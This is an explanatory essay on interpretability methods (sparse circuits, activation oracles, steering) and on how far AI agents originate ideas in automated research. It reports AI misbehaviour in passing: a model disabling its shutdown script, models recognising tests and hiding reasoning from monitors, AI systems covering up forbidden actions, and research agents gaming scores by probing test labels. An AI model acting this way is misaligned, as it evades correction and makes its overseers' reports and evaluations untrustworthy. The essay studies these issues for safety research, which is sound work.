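A third proposal is to change the networks. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues for this in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. His team trains language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. To find a circuit, they replace everything outside it with its average value and check that the model still performs the task.

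One of these circuits determines whether quoted text in Python code closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, another distinguishes the two types, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text. Gao compares such circuits with a well-known one from 2022, which picks the right name in sentences like the earlier one about Alice and Bob. The 2022 circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and doesn't cover the MLP layers. Gao's team explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and he says a person can often understand such a circuit fully in a day.

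Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team built new models that are easier to interpret, whereas the 2022 circuit comes from an existing one. Neurons and connections picked at random from the sparse models are also much less readable than those in the published circuits. He accepts that the approach itself can't scale to frontier models, but he hopes that a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, would reveal recurring patterns that make the next model easier to interpret.

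A commenter on the post doubts that the goal is attainable, because a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could overturn the answer. Good approximate arguments might be enough, but in some networks, when researchers disable one component, others compensate, so the experiment gives a misleading result. The commenter still wants this research to continue, because its results may apply to future AI systems that look very different from today's.

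### What agents could do with a new ontology

Gao argues that ambitious interpretability work does get feedback. Researchers can replace a network's activations with values predicted from written explanations and measure how much worse the network performs. Every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest measures, so researchers use weaker measures and tighten them as methods improve. An agent with no talent for conceptual work could do much of this, including improving a sparse training method or a parameter decomposition on networks with known answers.

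*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) gives some idea of how well agents work with an ontology that people have supplied, in this case SAE features. Given a concept, the best agent scored 92.9 for choosing features that respond selectively to it, close to the expert score of 98.9. For using features to steer a model's output, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts 57.8. Current agents are therefore much better at finding the right feature than at controlling a model with it, even when they don't have to question whether features are the right unit.

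These scores can't be used to choose between weights, curves and sparse networks, because each score depends on its own choice of units. Agents would help to develop every candidate, but people would still have to choose among them unless a test on real models favoured one. Having several candidates also weakens the premise that frontier models need concepts nobody has. At least three appeared or matured in 2025, so the right concept may already be published, even if nobody can show that it is the right one.

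### Training a model to read activations

A trained interpreter is a model that learns to describe another model's activations in words, without being given a fixed list of features. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes the promise as "interpretability via the bitter lesson", because researchers train the interpreter directly on activations instead of designing probes or analysing circuits.

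| Tool | Input | Training signal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | Match with a known answer | An answer in words |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations | How well a second model can rebuild the activations from the description | A description |
| Predictive concept decoder | Activations and a question | Accuracy in predicting text and behaviour | A short list of active concepts and an answer |

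In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues developed the first of these tools from an earlier method called LatentQA. An oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Researchers take a vector from the original model's residual stream and insert it into an early layer of the copy, where it fits because the two models have the same number of dimensions. They then add a question in ordinary language and adjust a small set of extra weights until the copy answers correctly.

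The training set has about a million examples. Around 600,000 of them ask for the words just before or after a given position in a text, so a computer can generate the answers without human labels. The rest include classification tasks and questions with known answers. More varied training data consistently improved the oracles.

In one test, a model has been trained to help the user guess a secret word, such as "tree", without ever saying it, as in the game Taboo. The researchers take activations from the marker that opens the model's turn and ask the oracle for the secret word. According to Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a blog version of the paper, the oracle was trained on the original model, before that model learned the game. The oracle had therefore never encountered a model with such a secret. The forum version of *Activation Oracles* reports that oracles beat every other method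 on two of three such tests. On the third, they beat the other methods that use a model's internals.

Accuracy depends heavily on which layer the oracle reads. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) tested each combination of oracle and method on 6,000 samples (20 secret words, 100 prompts and three ways of asking). On Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model, the oracle named the right word in 6% of cases when it read halfway through the network and in 41% at three quarters of the way through. The experimenters could choose the better layer because they knew the secrets, which an auditor would not. An oracle that reads several layers together would avoid the choice. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues credit this idea to their colleague Niclas Luick in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026).

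Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, don't need questions with known answers. They resemble an SAE with a passage of text in place of the list of feature strengths. One model turns the activations h into a description, and another uses only the description to produce an estimate ĥ of the original activations. Training reduces the difference:

‖h − ĥ‖²

A false detail in the description increases this error only if it moves ĥ away from h, so details that the second model has learned to ignore don't affect it. Anthropic acknowledges that the description might include the describing model's own inferences as if they were contents of the activations.

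Predictive concept decoders, from the research organisation Transluce, answer questions about a model's behaviour in two steps. An encoder turns the model's activations into a short list of active concepts from a large learned set. A language model then answers the question using only this list. The encoder does not receive the question, so the list has to be useful for many questions. People can inspect the list, which makes this tool less opaque than an oracle, although they must still work out what each concept means.

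### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that oracles often give answers too vague to be wrong and make up confident details when pressed for specifics. Many of their successes come from reconstructing the prompt rather than reading the model's internal state. Oracles are trained mostly to predict nearby words, so they can recover the text around an activation and paraphrase it. They are also capable language models, so they can sometimes answer by reasoning on their own.

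More training doesn't always help. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles trained on activations from models that play Taboo. These oracles developed blind spots for the secret words they had trained on. A forum post with the same title, about the same study, explains that the information was still available inside the oracle, since disabling some of its middle and late layers brought the missing word back. The failing oracles were usually confident, so an auditor couldn't have used their confidence to detect the problem.

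In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of usefulness. They built a system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. Agents then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Those that could consult activation-reading tools did no better than those that read only the transcript.

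*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the study, reports that the agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, could make five calls to one of three tools, which included activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. The team had chosen these tools because each had helped in earlier games with specially trained models. Success at finding planted secrets is therefore a poor guide to how useful a tool will be on ordinary behaviour. The tools may have read real information that the agent could already get from the transcript. They might still help with a model that leaves its reasons out of the transcript.

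### Where the human concepts went

Researchers who use a trained interpreter don't have to say in advance what the units of a network are, but they still have to decide what to ask. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used one such interpreter, an oracle, to find out whether a model treated its situation as a test. The question offered two options, "evaluation" and "deployment", and the team asked it with the options in both orders in case the oracle was biased towards the last one. Someone had to suspect that the difference between tests and real use mattered before the oracle could report on it. *AuditBench* (2026), which evaluates methods of finding hidden behaviours, gives its auditing agent even less freedom, because the oracle answers the same default question five times at every position in 50 prompts.

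An open question such as "What is this model thinking about?" relies on fewer assumptions, but the answer still comes in human words. If a model used a concept that people have no word for, the interpreter would give the nearest familiar word or a long paraphrase. Someone might recognise a new concept from the paraphrase, but an oracle's training doesn't reward it for pointing out that its usual words don't fit.

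The Othello network shows how a powerful tool for reading a model can keep researchers from discovering how the model represents information. A small nonlinear network could already read the colour of each square, and people found the labels "mine" and "my opponent's" only because a linear method failed to read the colours. A trained interpreter is far more powerful than that small network, so it could correctly answer whether a square was black every time without anyone learning how the model represents the board.

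An auditor who wants to know whether a model is lying needs a reliable answer more than a theory of representation. But trained interpreters are unreliable, and checking their answers requires other evidence about the network. They therefore reduce the need for new concepts when their answers can be tested independently, but otherwise they mostly hide that need.

An automated researcher with little conceptual ability could be very productive at generating training questions, training interpreters on them and scoring the interpreters on planted secrets. *Retrieval is Enough* suggests that agents might not even need to train interpreters. It gave an agent a database of activations paired with the text they came from. The agent searched the database, formed hypotheses and tested them by building linear probes, and it outperformed activation oracles at discovering and detecting concepts. But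 such agents might optimise a flawed score. For example, an oracle can get many answers right by paraphrasing the prompt, and no one can design a test to exclude that explanation until someone has thought of it.

### Useful work without a complete explanation

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer aims to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measures progress on "proxy tasks", which are tests on current models that stand in for the real goal.

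The team gives several reasons. Current models, unlike earlier ones, behave in ways worth studying, such as recognising tests or resisting shutdown. Ambitious work had progressed less than the team hoped, and most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and use tools. The team also regrets spending much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of SAEs without learning much about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. It wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that AI as capable as people will arrive in two to five years.

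Its leading example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Nanda also used to open the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers took the activations on two contrasting prompts and used their difference as a direction v for "this is a test". They then subtracted a multiple of it while the model ran:

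h' = h − c·v

The rate rose to about 8%. Anthropic had put years of work into SAEs, but they did no better than this one subtraction.

The team could sometimes explain a model's behaviour without access to its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro had disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, and this looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and found confusion over two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

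Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that his team previously sought mainly to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic science, but at several levels of abstraction.

Lindsey's reasons come mostly from recent events. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of its situation influenced it. Developers also need to catch misbehaviour as it happens, and reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to do that. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing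 out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Whether task scores select against understanding

If researchers judge interpretability by performance on tasks, they may filter out the work that explains most. A method that uses a model's internals takes more effort than a prompt, and it has to beat the prompt to count as progress. By this standard, a study that explains how a model represents something but improves no score ranks below one that only improves the score. The subtraction used on Sonnet 4.5 changed the model's behaviour without showing how the model recognises a test. After several years of such selection, researchers could have many useful tricks without knowing why they work.

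Google DeepMind replies that a task can test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Correctly predicting the effect of an experiment is another test. The team lets researchers follow their curiosity on a project for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then asks for an objective test.

Google DeepMind's own examples partly support the critics. Lindsey's group finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during research. One project he supervised began with a vague question about the nature of the "Assistant", the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the activations that corresponds to the Assistant, so two weeks would have been too short. Google DeepMind concedes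 that the project might have failed if it had started from a task. It attributes the group's success to "great research taste" and early access to new models, which it doesn't expect most readers to have.

Gao objects that a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning on future models, and he expects many pragmatic methods to fail at some point. Another commenter on his post argues that using a signal to correct a model creates training pressure to hide the signal. A deeper explanation might let developers correct the cause of the behaviour instead, which would be harder for the model to evade. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it on a frontier model. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

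Automated researchers would help most, and soonest, if the pragmatic approach is right, because proxy tasks supply the scores that agents need. Google DeepMind notes in its review of the field's recent progress that some investigations are now systematic enough for agents to carry out. But agents can try thousands of methods on one task, which makes it more likely that the best-scoring method exploits a quirk of the test. The team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss more careful deception.

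The strongest examples of success without new concepts also depend on conditions that may not last. Researchers explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading its written reasoning, but Lindsey's examples suggest that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Monitors that read activations could take over some of this work. However, they usually learn from labelled examples, so they are best at detecting kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has already thought to collect.

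## AI-run studies: telling who had the idea from who did the work

In 2026, several teams credited AI agents with discoveries about neural networks or with better ways of training them. Whether this counts against the view that AI researchers will reach conceptual breakthroughs late depends on who had the ideas. An idea is AI-originated if the AI came up with it, while work is only AI-executed if the AI carried out an idea that people supplied. Most studies contain both, so a single label for a whole study is not very informative.

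### Seven parts of a study

It is more useful to divide a study into seven parts and ask who supplied each. The discovery of "mine" and "my opponent's" in the Othello network serves as an example.

| Part | In the Othello case |
|---|---|
| Question | How does the network represent the colour of a square? |
| Ontology | Directions in the space of activations |
| Hypothesis | The network distinguishes "mine" from "my opponent's", not black from white |
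| Method | A linear probe |
| Execution | Collecting activations, training the probe and measuring its accuracy |
| Interpretation | The network represents the board linearly after all |
| Selection | Deciding which of the labels tried to report |

An agent given the hypothesis in its instructions could have done nearly all the work, but the decisive idea would have come from a person.

A finished paper rarely contains enough evidence to settle who supplied each part. Four kinds of evidence would help:

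- **Prompts and full logs.** With these, a reader can check whether an idea first appears in a person's message or in an agent's.
- **Discarded runs.** If people pick four good results from 80 runs, the agents' success rate is 5%, and people did much of the selecting. Without the other 76 runs, nobody can distinguish this from four successes in four attempts.
- **A search for earlier statements of the idea.** It has to cover blog posts and other terminology, since several groups gave activation patching different names.
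- **Reruns without the human hint.** If agents repeatedly reach the same idea without the hint, they didn't need it.

The search is the least reliable of these checks, because language models learn from much of the published literature. An agent can reproduce an idea without citing its source, and new wording can hide the match. Within the project, the idea then comes from the agent, although a person had it first.

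It is fairer to judge an AI agent by how far it went beyond its sources than to require an idea with no predecessor. Human researchers also build on what they have read, and attribution graphs combined mostly published parts. The agent's contribution is easier to judge if researchers use questions whose answers are still unpublished, or a model whose training ended before the idea appeared.

### Who supplied what in four projects

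Two of the projects concern interpretability. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of agents that forms and tests hypotheses about how models work. *SAEScientist-Bench* measures how well agents can find the SAE feature for a given concept.

The other two come from Anthropic and concern alignment training, which can change a model's behaviour without explaining it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

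| Part | Mechanist | SAEScientist-Bench | Weak-to-strong project | Ten-failures project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | People chose the topics | People | People | People |
| Ontology | Existing units, such as attention heads | People chose SAE features | Existing ideas about training | Existing ideas about training |
| Hypothesis | Agents, with unknown hints | Agents | Agents, within vague directions from people | Agents, with or without a human idea to start from |
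| Method | Agents chose from a library that people supplied | People | Agents | Agents, mostly adapting published methods |
| Execution | Agents | Agents | Agents | Agents |
| Interpretation | Agents | Agents | Agents, guided by a score | Agents, guided by a score |
| Selection | Not documented | Agents submitted one feature per task | People chose which methods to present | People set the rule |

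### What people gave Mechanist

A user of Mechanist describes a topic, and four agents propose hypotheses, run experiments, check the results and decide what to revise. People can step in at any stage. The agents can search a database of about 13,000 interpretability studies and another of 43 million papers from 26 fields. They also have a library of 32 methods, each with code, instructions and notes on how it tends to fail.

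Wang and colleagues report four case studies. The first builds on the known effect that if a model that prefers owls writes lists of numbers, a second model trained on those lists comes to prefer owls too. Mechanist tested whether a trait can also spread through data that seem to oppose it. It trained a model to give unsafe laboratory advice, kept only the answers that another model judged safe, and trained a student model on them. The student answered 48.6% of the test questions unsafely, compared with 20.3% for the untrained model and 18.3% for a student of an ordinary teacher.

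The second concerns beliefs. Suppose a prompt states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. Models sometimes answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final is, or "New Jersey" when asked where James thinks it is. In a model with a billion parameters, Mechanist found one attention head that matters for reporting James's belief. Disabling it cut accuracy on questions about beliefs from 86% to 34%. Disabling three other heads cut accuracy on the factual questions from 78% to 21%.

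In the third, Mechanist strengthened whichever of these heads were relevant to each question. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 15.3 percentage points, depending on the model, while a hint in the prompt added at most 3.1 points. In the fourth, it searched an existing SAE trained on a DNA-generating model and found a feature for α-helices, a common spiral structure in proteins. Amplifying this feature raised the predicted helical content from 43.8% to 56.6%, while amplifying a random feature had no such effect.

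All four apply existing units and methods to a new case. The first hypothesis is probably the most original step, but even it is close to the owl experiment.

It is also unclear how much of the thinking the agents did. Wang and colleagues write in one place that Mechanist defined the three kinds of question in the belief study, and in another that research on human psychology motivated "our distinction" between them. They thank a colleague for investigating DNA generation with the same model, but don't explain what he contributed to the fourth case. They promise to publish the user's input for each result, which could settle much of this. Mechanist deserves credit for the distinction if the user asked only for a study of belief, but not if the request already listed the three kinds of question. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many topics led nowhere.

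In a separate test, Mechanist worked from requests as broad as improving the safety of language models through interpretability. GPT-5.6 Sol rated Mechanist's hypotheses higher for novelty, impact and testability than those of Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and AI Scientist, an earlier system for automated research. All three systems used the same underlying model, so the advantage came from what Wang's team built around it. Mechanist's hypotheses were less varied without the database of earlier studies. These results are good evidence that agents can propose hypotheses from a general request, but weaker evidence that the hypotheses are original, because a high novelty rating may mean only that GPT-5.6 Sol recognised no close match.

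The evidence that Mechanist can carry out experiments is stronger. Wang and colleagues gave each system the main claims of 16 interpretability papers, without the papers, and three human experts judged the resulting experiments. Mechanist scored between 83% and 92% on four aspects of reliability, about 9 to 13 points above Claude Code. In one experiment, Mechanist used the required method but Claude Code substituted another. The supplied library probably explains part of Mechanist's lead.

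*SAEScientist-Bench* leaves less doubt about who did what, because people supplied the question, the features and the method. An agent receives a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and a dictionary of 131,072 features from one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. It writes up to 64 texts at a time, learns which features respond to them, and submits one feature. The benchmark averages 20 such tasks over three runs, so the score includes failures as well as successes. The best of ten agents, Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, against 85.6 for features that experts had chosen. Agents could write texts that ruled out wrong candidates, but even with so much supplied, they often misread their measurements.

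### Whether a human starting idea helps

The weak-to-strong project stands in for a future problem, in which people will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small language model labels training examples, making many mistakes. The agents must train a larger model on these labels so that it does better than its teacher. Their score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (method − weak teacher) / (training on correct labels − weak teacher)

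If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the larger model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that reaches 75% scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents the project as a test of whether Claude can speed up alignment research as well as the development of its own successors.

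People gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, progressed more slowly and ended with a lower score. The variety of the directions may have mattered more than their content.

Chen and colleagues obtained a different result four months later. For each of ten kinds of bad behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tested them on three to five benchmarks. The team paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety for 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

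Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best score from roughly 150 methods. Taking the best of so many inflates the result. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high on average.

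The team then compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. In another test, on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), the team gave five agents five different human ideas, which didn't help either. These runs began with a wider range of methods, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts.

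Chen and colleagues caution that the comparison "does not test whether human ideas help", because every run, including those without a person's proposal as a hint, could draw on a survey of published methods. When the team removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. This is weak evidence that the survey helped, because each condition had only one run.

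The agents' methods also drew heavily on the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of them followed an approach published in 2023. On deception, the best human idea and the best AI method both centered on training a model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. Both proposals cite the same earlier paper for this, although the agent got the paper's title and date wrong. The agent also added pairs of examples that differ only in whether a statement is true, so that the model learns to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything. That refinement may well have originated with the AI, but the main idea did not.

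The two Anthropic projects used different models, tasks and kinds of hint, so their results on human guidance don't contradict each other. Both projects still included some human ideas.

Wen and colleagues call some of their agents' methods "alien" and give Overlap Density as an example. This method selects training examples whose labels agree with how the strong model already groups the data. But Changho Shin and colleagues had used the term in 2024, in a theory of how weak teachers can train stronger students, so at least the name, and possibly part of the idea, came from the literature.

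The agents' cheating is a better candidate for an idea that came from the agents. Some agents changed their answer to one test question at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct label. None of the researchers had predicted this or the agents' other tricks, so the ideas did not come from them. But the ideas weren't new, since people have long used similar tricks in machine-learning competitions.

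### What carries over to interpretability

Agents could work in the same way on any interpretability problem with a comparable score, such as reducing an SAE's reconstruction error. People would still need to pay attention to the score. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. The best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. SAE researchers had similar trouble with the tanh penalty.

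Success on small models may not transfer either. Wen's team tried one of its best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems and found no clear improvement.

Alignment researchers can recognise deception or sycophancy in a conversation, so they can build several benchmarks for it and hold one back as a check. Interpretability researchers lack this advantage, because nobody can yet write a benchmark for the right units of explanation. The two projects therefore support the expectation that agents will improve methods within an existing ontology, but they provide little evidence about whether agents will find a new one. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

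### A research question without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that have no score to optimize. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who wrote the papers to review the results like conference submissions. One question, close to interpretability, was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from.

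This design makes it easier to judge who had the idea. The agents couldn't have learned the authors' answers from published text, and the authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use. People stepped in to fix a software fault, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

The agents did all the engineering, including repairing rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, though nine of eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors. Even so, the reviewers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

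Both reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses similar to their own early ideas, and the personas paper received 3 out of 4 for originality. The main problem was that the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data and gave them up too soon. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no approach of this kind could work.

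AI reviewers had found many of the same faults while the agents were still working. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Claude Opus 4.8 also powered the agents that beat 28 researchers' ideas in Chen's project. The projects differed in many ways, but the contrast suggests that a reliable score makes up for much of what these agents lack. An agent with a reliable score can discard a bad idea without having to work out why it is bad.

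It is harder to explain why the agents' hypotheses resembled the experts' early ideas. The agents may be good at forming hypotheses, or anyone who knew the literature might have started in the same place. The agents never reached the stage where the experts moved beyond those ideas.

Two papers are also a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they had spent months on their own answers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the problem isn't limited to one model, though stronger models have come out since.

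### Checking studies that agents write

A discovery should be verified before an agent is credited with it. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a system that checks interpretability studies by examining the code and its execution as well as the written account. Each study must follow a standard format, and the system applies explicit checks, including whether the code runs properly and whether the results replicate. In a test on 30 studies by people and AI agents, its judgements agreed with those of human experts, and it found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed.

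Such checks are needed because a write-up can describe a sensible method and omit how the agent obtained its score. Honest mistakes can be just as hard to resolve from the text alone. *Mechanist* identifies the model that gave unsafe laboratory advice as Qwen3.5-9B in the main text but as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the appendix. The difference matters because the standard experiment starts teacher and student from the same model. The code and logs would show which one the agents used.

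Chen and colleagues built some of these checks into the research. Before training a model, each agent had to describe its method and the reasons for it, and it couldn't change the description once the results arrived. A monitor compared the description with the code. Another monitor later found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of these, an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a lucky score. Fixed descriptions also help show where an idea came from, because they record what an agent proposed before anyone knows whether it works.

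But a study can pass every check of this kind and still contain no idea from the agent. A careful test of a hypothesis that a person typed into the prompt would do as well on these checks as a careful test of the agent's own hypothesis.

### What the laboratories' figures count

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure covers work that Claude leads under human supervision, and Claude could lead a project in this sense even if a person had chosen the question and the measure of success.

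AI agents' share of the work can differ greatly from their share of the ideas. Suppose people had spent 100 hours on the weak-to-strong project, choosing the problem, building the tests and writing the nine directions. The agents' 800 hours would then be 89% of the total, even though people had supplied the question and the score.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, where each task would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI adds that "people still set our research priorities". That statement covers who chooses the questions, but not who supplies the hypotheses and methods. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that people had to intervene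 in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. An intervention could be anything from a new password to a new idea, so this figure doesn't measure how often people supplied the ideas.

A laboratory's automation figures could rise steeply while people still supplied every new concept, or stay low while AI had the best ideas and people did most of the work. To measure how often AI supplies the ideas, a laboratory could choose finished projects at random, trace the central idea of each through the logs, and publish the results, including the cases where nobody can tell where the idea came from.

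## Whether AI systems are late to research taste and new concepts

AI agents have so far been better at running experiments than at coming up with the questions and conceptual frameworks behind them. The argument's second premise is that this gap will last, and that AI will automate the execution of research well before the formation of concepts.

### Why concepts may come late

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, spent months tuning the training of a GPT-2 model by hand, then let an agent work on it overnight. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, the agent found adjustments he had missed, including some that affect one another. Karpathy thinks people should step aside wherever an objective measure exists, but he doesn't expect the same progress elsewhere: "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse."

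Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a similar contrast. In one recurring test, Claude has to make code that trains a small model run as fast as possible. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. But Anthropic finds large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

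Researchers can't score a new ontology the way they can score an algorithm by its running time. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes empirical alignment research, which people can check by experiment, from conceptual alignment research, where they mostly have to judge the argument. Choosing an ontology for interpretability falls between the two, because researchers can test predictions they make with features or neurons, but these tests don't show whether a better unit exists.

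Carlsmith also notes that people can evaluate the process behind a piece of research as well as the research itself. They might trust an AI's concepts because its earlier ones turned out well, but that track record takes years to build. Cammarata, for instance, withdrew his interpretation of the car circuit only in 2026, six years after publishing it. The field also has only a handful of concepts as important as superposition, so a model has few examples to learn from.

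Carlsmith takes some comfort in the fact that other fields, including research on making AI more capable, have similar problems with evaluation. Companies therefore have strong reasons to solve them. But the solutions could come too late for safety research if AI is improving itself quickly by then.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"* (May 2026), gives another reason for delay. He pasted part of an unpublished essay from 2012 into ChatGPT, which named him as the author but couldn't explain how it had identified him. Lee calls this implicit knowledge and points out that language models acquire it only in training. Human scientists keep forming hunches as they work, but an agent's weights stay fixed, so it can keep what it learns from an experiment only in its limited working memory or its notes. Lee compares this to hiring a different temporary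 worker every week, each of whom starts by reading the last one's notes.

This is a handicap in interpretability, since Olah's team credits its belief that features are understandable to thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. But long experience can also entrench a mistake, as it may have done with the cat-and-car neuron. Developers can train their next model on records of experiments, although that adds months to each round of learning.

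Some evidence suggests that models can work out unfamiliar rules within a single session. In *Import AI 469*, Jack Clark (2026) describes DiG-bench, a set of 70 games that test whether an AI system can discover unwritten rules by exploring. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, thinks the results show "some creative intuition" in the company's Fable model. But a game has definite rules that its designer knows, while nobody knows whether a neural network has one correct set of units.

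### Choosing the next experiment

Research taste includes two kinds of judgement that may develop at different speeds. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure taste, distinguishes between them. Strategic taste is judging which problem to work on, which in interpretability includes choosing an ontology. Tactical taste is judging how to pursue a chosen problem, for example which experiment to run next.

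Anthropic tested the tactical taste of various Claude models using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed the models the work up to that point, and asked each what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

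Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Each figure is based on 129 moments and has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next step had been strong, the models won only about 20%.

The second result matters because a model that took over a project would face both kinds of moment. With win rates of 64% and 20%, it would beat the researcher more than half the time only if over 68% of the researcher's decisions were poor. The judge also knew how the researcher's step had turned out, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so the judge couldn't see any faults that trying it would have revealed. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore better evidence that models are improving than that they match people.

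### Choosing between projects

*TastyBench* uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations, as a measure of strategic taste that doesn't need expert judges. The team collected 200 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning and kept the 38 that proposed better algorithms for reasoning tasks. One language model summarised each paper's idea without its results. Other models then compared the ideas in pairs, and the team checked how well the resulting ranking matched the ranking by citation velocity.

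Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all about equally poor at this, and giving them longer summaries of the methods hardly helped. The team concluded that these models don't have superhuman taste, but hesitated to call them worse than people because it considers citation velocity a flawed metric. All three models are also now old.

An important idea can receive few citations at first. A 2021 paper applied dictionary learning to BERT two years before the method became popular, but a test based on early citations would have penalised anyone who recognised its promise. All 38 papers also addressed the same broad problem, so the test mostly measured the choice of approach to that problem.

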